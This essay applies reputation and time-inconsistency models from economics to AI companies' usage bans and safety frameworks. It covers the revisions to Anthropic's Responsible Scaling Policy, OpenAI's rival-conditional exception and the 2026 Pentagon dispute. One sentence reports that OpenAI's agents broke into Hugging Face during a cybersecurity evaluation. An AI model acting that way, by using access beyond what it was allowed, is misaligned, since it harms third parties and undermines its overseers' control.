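The 30% risk greatly reduces the value of trust because it compounds each year. The company has only a 70% chance of still benefiting from trust next year, so it behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That makes the future benefits of trust worth about $51 million (0.63/0.37 × $30 million). The benefit could end because a larger firm buys the company, or because a law imposes the same ban on everyone, which removes the advantage of having promised it. Grossman likewise finds in *A Generic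 Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation* that how well reputation works depends critically on the policymaker's prospects of survival and on the public's memory.

Theory can't determine how long that memory lasts. Barro and Gordon assumed one period of distrust, but found that other lengths also fit their model and said they had no satisfactory way to choose among them. In the basic model, permanent distrust works best because it is the strongest deterrent and the government never triggers it. That changes when people can mistake bad luck for a broken promise. If customers sometimes see an honest correction as a betrayal, a company facing permanent distrust may be afraid to fix a bad rule.

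The gain should be estimated as carefully as the loss, because a contract with a headline value of $200 million may bring in only $50 million of profit. At that profit, even the company facing the 30% yearly risk would just barely keep its promise. But customers come back, and if breaking the promise brings in a profit of g every year, the company gains g/(1 − δ) in total. The condition for keeping the promise then reduces to g ≤ p·δ·V. With the starting figures, the company would break its promise for a forbidden customer worth more than $27 million a year in profit. Patience does little to help the company keep its promise here, because a patient company values the future profits as highly as the future trust.

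To be credible, a promise must also be one the company would keep even when it gets the best offer it will ever receive for breaking it. A company that refused $50 million last year has given outsiders little reason to expect it to refuse $500 million.

### When nobody knows what kind of company it is

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows what the company wants. In practice, outsiders can't tell whether its leaders would keep a promise regardless of what they could gain by breaking it, or are only waiting for a large enough gain. This uncertainty can lead opportunistic leaders to keep their promises for a long time.

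To see why, suppose everybody knows for certain that trust will stop mattering after ten years. In the tenth year the company has no future trust to protect, so it breaks its promise. Everyone can foresee this and distrusts the company that year whatever it does. It therefore has no future trust to protect in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. So the company seems unable to build a reputation at all if everyone knows when that reputation will stop mattering.

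Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt is enough to stop this unravelling. In their example, a chain store faces a possible rival in one town after another. If a rival enters and the store starts a price war, both lose money. An ordinary store would rather share the market, and if rivals are certain the store is ordinary, they all enter. But suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage later rivals to enter. Rivals expect it to fight, so they stay away. If a rival would gain as much from an unopposed entry as it would lose in a price war, rivals stay away until only three towns are left, however many there were at the start. If the chance is one in a hundred, they stay away until six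 are left.

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) applied this analysis to governments, as did Barro. In Barro's model, a government is either committed and always delivers zero inflation, or opportunistic and does whatever serves it best. If its term is long enough, the opportunistic government begins by imitating the committed one. It then keeps its word with a probability that falls each period, and in the last period it is certain to break its word.

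An opportunistic government starts to waver at a point that depends on its impatience and on how much people trusted it to begin with. If people initially see a one-in-ten chance that it is committed, and its discount rate is 10% a period (a discount factor of about 0.91), it starts to waver two periods before the last. At a discount rate of 50%, it starts seven periods before the last. At 100% or more, it breaks its word at once. Models of this kind have some historical support. King and Lu (2021) found in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* that US inflation between 1969 and 2005 is consistent with a model of evolving reputation. Usage policies have not existed long enough for a similar test.

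Barro's results give reason not to rely on a clean record. As long as an opportunistic government would be certain to keep its word, people learn nothing from seeing a government do so. Near the end, each kept promise makes people more confident that the government is committed, but an opportunist also becomes more likely to cheat, and the two effects cancel out. At a discount rate of 10%, people who have never seen a broken promise still face a 45% chance of one in each of the final periods.

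If a company has banned military work for three years without receiving a serious offer, an opportunist in its place would have the same clean record. Rosenstock makes a related distinction between signals a company can send without changing its behaviour much and signals that may be incompatible with competing successfully.

People learn more about a company's commitment when it refuses a large offer than when it refuses a small one. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a company is committed, and think a committed company would always refuse a large offer but an opportunist would refuse one time in five. After a refusal, that chance rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. By this reasoning, people learned something about Anthropic in February 2026, when it lost its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. How much they learned depends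 on how likely an opportunist would have been to do the same, and an opportunist might well have refused if it expected to win customers by doing so.

A race to build powerful AI brings the last period closer. Suppose a company's leaders expect that within three years one developer will have a system so valuable that customers and governments must deal with it regardless of its record. Trust then earns the company money for only three more years, and the $270 million in the example falls to about $73 million. The leaders' belief is enough to change what they do, even if it is wrong. An approaching stock market listing could have a similar effect on executives who plan to sell their shares soon after. Anthropic and OpenAI were both pushing towards a listing in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

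The effect may be weaker than this suggests. Nobody knows when a race will end, and an uncertain end acts like the 30% yearly risk in the table, which weakens a reputation without destroying it. Trust might also matter more after the race, because governments would have to decide who may run such a system. Leaders who expect that have a strong reason to protect their reputation now.

### What lost trust has cost so far

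Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, so it presumably feared losing more than it expected to earn. By 2025, when it deleted its list of forbidden applications, the balance had changed. The gain may have grown, or Google may have become less worried about how its staff would react. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because even the company doesn't know how many good candidates never applied.

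The Pentagon dispute of 2026 stirred up tech workers again. Bloomberg reported that they rallied to Anthropic's side and urged Amazon, Microsoft and other companies to take the same position. That is evidence of strong feeling, but to estimate V, one would need to know how many of these workers later changed jobs or turned down offers because of the dispute.

Customers' reactions are easier to observe. On Friday 27 February, hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which Fortune (2026) valued at up to $200 million. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to track what people did with their apps over the following days.

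On Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often as on Friday. From Saturday to Tuesday, deletions averaged three times their rate over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday. Claude, which had ranked 124th on Apple's US App Store a month earlier, reached first place, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday.

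Actual use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Some of Claude's rise had other causes. Anthropic had recently advertised during the Super Bowl, which raised its daily users by 11% according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, and had just made it easier to import saved information from other chatbots.

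Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear, and later figures only partly resolve this. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, found that deletions of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, so the anger lasted beyond the first headlines. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a much smaller margin than before the dispute, and in May it reached a billion monthly users.

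Market shares moved further. Fortune (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the audience for AI assistants had first dropped below half in March and had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May. But Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, held 27.7%, while Claude held only 10.3%. Huang attributes Gemini's growth to its place on Android phones and in Google's other services. Claude's US share did rise from 4.4% to nearly 14% in a year, but EMARKETER reported that ChatGPT was still losing a smaller proportion of its users than any rival, 25% compared with Claude's 36%.

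Claude's average revenue per mobile user in the US was $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). At that monthly rate, a million users who switch and stay are worth roughly $33 million a year, close to the V in the worked example. This is revenue before costs, and it leaves out business customers, who may pay far more and take longer to switch. Nobody has shown how many people switched for good because of the Pentagon deal, but the figure suggests that consumer anger would have to drive away millions of people for years to outweigh a large government contract.

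OpenAI's case also fits the formula poorly because the company had dropped its ban on military use two years earlier. Users punished it in 2026 for a deal that, by its own account, included limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They reacted to a prominent event, regardless of what the written policy allowed. If that is typical, a company that rewrites its rules when few people are paying attention may avoid most of the backlash at the time, then face it later over a contract that breaks no promise.

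The gain is just as hard to estimate. On the day of its Pentagon deal, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion from investors, more than 500 times the deal's maximum value. Goodwill with the government was probably worth more to OpenAI than the contract. Anthropic lost its contract because it kept its limits, and the president also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A company that expects such retaliation has to include the value of avoiding it in G.

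### Where the comparison with inflation breaks down

The government in Barro and Gordon's model gains from inflation only when it surprises people. Once everybody expects high inflation, that gain disappears, and the government is worse off than if it had been able to commit to low inflation. An AI company, however, earns the same from a contract its usage policy forbids whether or not anybody expected it to sign. It can sign even if nobody trusts it, and if the profits exceed the value of trust every year, it has no reason to want a binding promise. Someone else would then have to pressure the company to make its policy harder to change.

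The punishment also works differently. In the inflation models, people punish the government without intending to, because each makes the best forecast they can and expected inflation rises as a result. Barro points out that in a large population no individual gains by pretending to expect something else. Recruits who ask for more pay because they no longer believe a company's ban do much the same. Boycotts are more fragile, because a customer who prefers ChatGPT gives something up by leaving and has almost no effect alone. The part of V that depends on people protecting themselves is therefore more dependable than the part that depends on protest.

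The inflation rate is also public, so a promise of 2% is easy to check, whereas few outsiders can see a company's government contracts, and companies sometimes change their policies without announcing it. Even when a contract is known, people can disagree about whether it breaks a rule against, for example, helping to develop weapons. Each of these obstacles lowers p. A clear benchmark matters in the inflation model too, because people judge the government against the rate it announced. A company could provide such a benchmark by saying in advance what would count as breaking its word.

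Central banks make many small decisions, so the public gets frequent chances to learn whether they keep their word, and no single lapse gains them much. An AI company might face one enormous offer in a decade, and it can keep every small promise and still break the most important one when that offer comes. The harm may also be permanent, unlike inflation, which a government can bring back down. A company can't take back a surveillance database that a customer has already built with its model.

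### Promises with a penalty attached

If reputation is too weak, someone could add a penalty for breaking a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such penalties for companies racing to build an AI technology. The model covers safety precautions during development, so it is closer to a safety framework than to a usage policy.

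In each round of the race, a company either takes precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them. Two competitors share a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A company that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. In the numerical examples, the race lasts 100 rounds on average, the shared income adds up to 400, and the prize is 10,000.

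Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, companies choose safety without pressure. If it is below about 33%, everyone is better off moving fast. In between, companies would all be better off with precautions, but each has a reason to skip them. Penalising every company that skips precautions helps in this middle range, but it also discourages useful risk-taking when the danger is low, and a regulator often can't know in advance how dangerous a new technology is.

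In Han and colleagues' model, two competing companies can agree beforehand to take precautions, and the agreement counts only if both accept it. If one then cheats, its competitor or an outside institution can slow it down, although a competitor that does this also slows itself. A company that makes no promise faces no penalty, but its competitor will usually skip precautions as well. When companies tended to copy more successful ones, these voluntary promises led to good outcomes for society at every level of risk in a short race. At middle levels of risk, they produced more safety than punishment alone.

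A usage policy lacks two features that make these promises work. Each company publishes its policy on its own, so a company that refuses weapons work gets no matching restraint from its rivals. It also usually faces no fixed penalty for breaking its word. Even in the model, some companies keep their own promises but leave others the burden of punishing those that break theirs, which is a reason to prefer that an outside institution do the punishing.

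In the worked example, if outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a reversal, the expected loss of trust is $135 million, too little to protect the promise against a $200 million gain. If the company must also pay an immediate fine of F whenever they notice, the expected loss becomes 0.5 × ($270 million + F), which reaches $200 million when F is $130 million. A company that expected to break its promise would be reluctant to accept such a penalty, so accepting it would help outsiders tell committed companies from opportunists. A fine of $1 million would not help, because an opportunist could treat it as a small cost of doing business.

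## Writing the rule and its exceptions

A penalty for breaking a promise works only if people can tell when the company has broken it, which depends on how the promise is worded. The wording also determines how much room the company has to respond to wars, attacks and other events it can't foresee. More room makes a rule easier to keep but gives others less reason to rely on it. Economists call this the trade-off between credibility and flexibility.

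### Four ways to write the same ban

A company that doesn't want its models used for mass surveillance could put that in writing in at least four ways.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | "No customer may use our models for mass surveillance." | The company may feel forced to break it in an emergency |
| Rule with an escape clause | The same ban, "except for up to 90 days after an outside panel confirms an emergency" | The company may stretch the meaning of "emergency" |
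| Promise conditional on rivals | The same ban, "as long as our three largest rivals enforce it too" | A single rival can end it |
| Stated goal | "We aim to end such uses by 2028 and will report our progress twice a year." | Missing the goal breaks no promise |

An absolute ban is the easiest rule to check, and it suits uses that no emergency could justify, such as designing a nerve agent. For other uses, the company may later find that keeping the ban does obvious harm. If it then breaks the ban, people learn not to take its other absolute bans literally. An escape clause avoids this by announcing the exception in advance.

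A conditional promise is meant for competitive markets, where a sale that one company turns down may go to a rival. A stated goal is the least demanding commitment, but it can still have some effect because missing a public target is embarrassing.

### Why an exception needs a price

No government can list in advance every shock that would justify setting a monetary rule aside. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard therefore considered a mixed strategy, in which the government follows a simple rule in normal times and uses its own judgement in unusual ones. A mixed strategy can work better than either a rigid rule or case-by-case decisions.

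Even in years when nobody uses it, an exception makes the rule less valuable to the company, because people allow for the chance that somebody will. Suppose an engineer would accept $30,000 a year less to work at a company with a firm ban on weapons work. If an exception lets the company suspend the ban, and the engineer sees a one-in-ten chance each year that it will, the engineer might accept only $27,000 less.

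Something also has to stop the government from calling every year unusual. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and that incurs a fixed penalty if it overrides the banker. After a small shock, overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the banker's policy stands. After a large shock, the government would override that policy, so the banker changes it just enough to prevent this. The best penalty in the model is greater than zero but finite.

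In a simple example, a company bans all military work but may suspend the ban for a year if it pays a fixed sum into an outside fund. In nine years out of ten, a defence ministry makes an ordinary offer worth $200 million to the company after allowing for lost trust. In the tenth year, attackers disable part of the power grid and the army needs the company's model to help restore it. Suspending the ban is then worth $800 million to the company, because its own data centres need the power. Each suspension costs the people who relied on the ban $300 million.

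| Payment for each suspension | Ordinary offer | Emergency | Combined effect over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | Suspends the ban | Suspends the ban | $400m loss |
| $400m | Keeps the ban | Suspends the ban | $500m gain |
| $1bn | Keeps the ban | Keeps the ban | No change |

With a $50 million payment, the nine ordinary suspensions each do $100 million more harm than good. Their total net harm of $900 million outweighs the $500 million benefit in the emergency. The payment cancels out, since the fund receives what the company pays. An exception this cheap is therefore worse than no exception. With any payment between $200 million and $800 million, the company would suspend the rule in the emergency but not under ordinary pressure.

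However, a fixed payment sorts cases only by how much the company gains, regardless of the reason. If the ministry makes an ordinary offer worth $900 million, the company will pay the $400 million and accept it. No single payment would then stop the ordinary offer and still allow the emergency work. In Lohmann's model, only a large economic shock makes overriding attractive, so the size of the gain is a good guide to the need. A company can gain as much from a large contract as from an emergency, so its escape clause also has to define an emergency.

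*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Maurice Obstfeld, 1997) describes a further danger of exceptions. A government promises to hold its currency at a fixed value but keeps the option of devaluing in a severe slump, accepting a penalty if it does. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Higher wages make the country's exports more expensive and raise unemployment, so the government devalues after a shock it would otherwise have endured. The same escape clause can therefore lead to calm or crisis, depending on what people expect.

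This can happen to the company too. Suppose taking an ordinary offer would lose the company $270 million worth of trust, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 researchers. If staff and customers already assume that the company will drop the ban, they stop giving it credit for the ban, and it has no trust left to lose. Its gain from an ordinary offer then rises from $200 million to $470 million. This exceeds the $400 million payment, so the company suspends the ban, as they expected. A payment of $600 million would prevent this and still let the company help in the emergency.

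### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company replacing one form of promise with another. It is a safety framework, but a usage ban raises the same drafting problems.

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its precautions.

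It also described how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the danger point, so that it could not become dangerous between two tests. If a test triggered a warning and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and resume only after showing that the test had been too cautious or putting the precautions in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

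The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could. It also refused to use its competitors as an excuse when classifying its own models, writing that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

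Thirteen months later, a footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including that from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

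Markets normally include competitors with weaker safeguards, whereas rogue states on the verge of causing a global catastrophe are rare. The change was also easy to miss. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but the wider exception isn't among them.

This revision kept the promise to pause but narrowed it. When Anthropic couldn't meet a required standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It would pause training if the model in training was at least as capable as one whose security measures weren't ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that wording and the exception for rivals. But it no longer required the third level of security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the threats at that level didn't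 warrant it. Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the same month it first put that level into force.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. It turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Version 3 relied mostly on conditional promises and stated goals, whereas version 2 had been a rule with an escape clause.

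Anthropic's main conditional promises cover two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

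Both promises depend on evidence that is hard to get, and without that evidence Anthropic is free to go ahead. A single careless competitor cancels the second promise. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of showing that their precautions are strong, the chance that all five do so is 33%. The old exception had the opposite default, requiring Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower them.

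Anthropic has also revised its definition of "highly capable" twice, in version 3.1 in April and version 3.4 in July. In version 3.0, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The July definition excludes a model that speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic explained that the threshold had proved difficult to define. That is believable, but a company that can redefine the condition of its promise has another way to avoid keeping it.

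Version 3.1 also added a softer assurance that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the conditional promises don't cover. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page.

The goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, which Anthropic set in February 2026, was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. Its internal method had to match everything that outside participants could find in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system that met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This shows that a goal can produce work even when missing it has no consequences. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the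 result itself.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has defended it with two main arguments. The first is that a promise made by one company alone can fail if its rivals continue development. If Anthropic paused and they didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

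Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If a delay would cost $1 billion, the staff who assess the model know that their reading of the evidence determines whether their employer loses $1 billion.

Such pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's was. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

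A strict usage ban can similarly give a company's staff a reason not to look hard for violations, if finding one would force the company to close its largest customer's account. This is a stronger argument for having someone else look than for dropping the ban. It is also much easier to establish whether a company has signed a contract for a forbidden use than whether a model is dangerous.

The first argument has a gap, because the old policy's 2024 exception already covered careless rivals. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception when it needed to. Instead, it removed the rule while writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong precautions, "has not yet arisen".

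In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think that keeping the promise and then using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk, even when it was adding a lot. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 footnote, which left the decision with Anthropic and required only an admission and some lobbying in return. Anthropic would have less to gain from that argument if an outside judge decided whether the exception applied and using it required more of the company.

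Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but object that people had relied on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects several of their accounts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy but should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

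Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, lists some benefits Anthropic may have gained from the impression that its promise was firm. Its staff could dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, the case closely fits time inconsistency, because Anthropic had already gained these benefits when it withdrew the promise.

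Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. Thomas wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which showed "pretty poor judgement". Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disagreed about its effect on regulation, because Anthropic had hoped governments would turn such commitments into law. Nobody seems to have counted the people who took a job or gave up another plan because of the pause commitment, so the size of the loss is unknown.

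Thomas also revealed that many Anthropic staff could see early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025. The public learned of the change on the day it took effect. An applicant who read the published policy in the meantime could not have known that Anthropic was considering a replacement.

People can confuse a clear rule with a firm one. A reader may know exactly what a rule requires today without knowing whether it will still exist next year. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, a critic complained that Anthropic's original policy did not say when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted in bold the sentence that stated them. He later explained that he meant only that the text drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

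Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

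But they value the new public risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and they note that the company did not lower any existing protection. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Losing the promise to pause troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

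On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore pause releases without having promised to. thezvi had doubted this in April, and pledged to admit the mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to say whether this pause will meet those conditions.

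A voluntary pause still gives others little basis for planning, because nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on it beforehand and the company can end it whenever it likes. It also covers only general release, whereas the 2023 promise covered training as well.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

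OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in two respects. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, whereas Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause also sets a floor, although a low one, since a company slightly more careful than the least careful developer may still be taking large risks. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead a second company to lower its safeguards, which could give a third a reason to follow. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

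In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). At the same time, it paused some of its training for two weeks. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

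Those reviews address a problem inside OpenAI. The reason for the 2025 exception was a competitor's conduct, which no company can fix alone. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and adjust them over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

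In such an agreement, each company would promise to hold back on the condition that the others do too. It can work if every company would rather stop together than race ahead alone. A company that prefers to race whatever the others do will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat. In the model by Han and colleagues, such agreements led to safer behaviour, but only because someone could punish a company that broke them.

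The companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that researchers already use.

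Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. That can make a model much better at long and difficult work without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

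This is a serious objection to perplexity, but not to shared limits. The exchange has already been useful, because each company needs to know what the others are doing to apply its own conditional promises. Anthropic had warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether its conditions applied. If companies publish comparable figures, that excuse becomes weaker.

An agreement between two companies would still not bind other developers. If a third developer is only a few months behind, both companies would soon face the choice that led Anthropic to drop its promise. A law could bind developers that would never sign such an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic.

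### A test for exceptions to usage bans

Someone drafting an exception to a usage ban should be able to answer four questions: who decides that it applies, on what evidence, at what cost to the company, and for how long. The table applies these questions to the three exceptions in the safety frameworks.

| Exception | Who decides | Evidence | Cost | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic's board, with governments consulted | A bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | A public explanation, as far as possible | No limit given |
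| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic's board | A rival passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards | Admitting the risk and lobbying for regulation | No limit given |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | A confirmed high-risk system from a rival without comparable safeguards | A public announcement, and safeguards that stay above the rival's | No limit given |

In all three, the company makes the final decision about its own exception, and none of the exceptions has an end date. Exceptions in usage policies tend to be looser still. Anthropic's exceptions for government customers and OpenAI's for approved partners depend only on the company's judgement, and neither company has to pay anything to grant one, which would be a payment of zero in the worked example.

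A ban on mass surveillance could have a stricter process for exceptions. The people who decide on them should not include anyone whose pay depends on the contract, and ideally they should not work for the company. They need to be able to meet within days, because if approval took six months, the company would probably break the ban in an emergency rather than wait.

The evidence that an exception applies should be an event that outsiders can see and that neither party to the contract controls. An exception "where necessary for national security" fails this test because the customer can always claim that it is necessary. Even a declared state of emergency isn't enough if the government that declares it is also the customer. A court order or a vote of the legislature would be better. Some evidence will be secret, but the company can still publish that it used the exception, when, and for what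 type of customer.

Setting the cost is harder, since nobody knows in advance how large the best ordinary offer will be. The policy could require the company to give up all profit from work it does under the exception. An ordinary contract then loses most of its appeal, however large it is, while a company facing a real emergency can still help at cost. A company may still want a government's goodwill more than the profit, so requiring it to make a fixed payment as well would help deter misuse.

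The exception should also expire automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the same people approve it again on fresh evidence. Otherwise the company has to decide to cut off a customer that depends on the model, and it will probably put that decision off. A surveillance database, for example, would outlast the permission to build it, so the clause should also require the customer to delete what it made under the exception and let someone check that it has.

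These terms make the exception slow, visible and expensive to use, which gives the company a reason to look for another way to escape the ban. The easiest is to delete the ban, much as Anthropic removed its promise to pause without invoking the exception it had written. If suspending a ban for 90 days requires an outside decision and costs $400 million, removing it permanently should be at least as difficult.

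## Controlling and disclosing amendments

Anthropic says in its usage policy that it will update the policy as technology and risks evolve. But the policy itself sets no notice period and doesn't require the company to explain or list its changes. A company that wanted to keep its bans despite a tempting offer could add rules for amending its policy.

| Amendment rule | What it prevents | How to comply in form only |
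|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Surprising people who have made plans | Post the change where few of them will look |
| Delay before a loosening takes effect | Dropping a ban to win the contract on offer | Announce every loosening the company might ever want, then choose later |
| Harder procedure for loosening than for tightening | A hasty decision under pressure | Call the loosening a clarification |
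| Written reason | Unexplained deletions | Give a reason that would fit any change |
| List of every changed commitment | Leaving out the unwelcome changes | List themes instead of rules |
| Redline | Edits missing from the list | Surround them with trivial edits |
| Protection for existing customers | Trapping people who have built products | Offer an exit too short to use |

These rules also have to apply to themselves. Otherwise the company can delete the delay on Monday and the ban on Tuesday.

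### Notice and delay

Anthropic gave a month's notice of its 2025 usage policy and slightly more of its 2026 one. Neither period is long enough for a customer to move a product to another supplier. Anthropic emails notice to its customers, but someone considering a job there has to keep checking the web page.

A long delay does more, because the company has to wait for its reward. In the earlier example, researchers accept $30 million a year less in pay because of a ban, and breaking the ban is worth $200 million. If the company is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.75, the future savings that depend on researchers' trust are worth only $90 million today, so the company breaks the ban.

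Now suppose that no loosening can take effect until three years after the company announces it. The $200 million is then worth about $84 million today (0.75³ × $200 million). If the researchers demand full pay as soon as they hear the announcement, the company still loses $90 million, so it keeps the ban. With a delay of D years, and outsiders certain to notice, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

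G·δᴰ ≤ V·δ/(1 − δ)

The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed for economic rules would be too short here, since the contract would still be worth about $113 million. But the ministry might buy from a rival while it waits, in which case a shorter delay would be enough.

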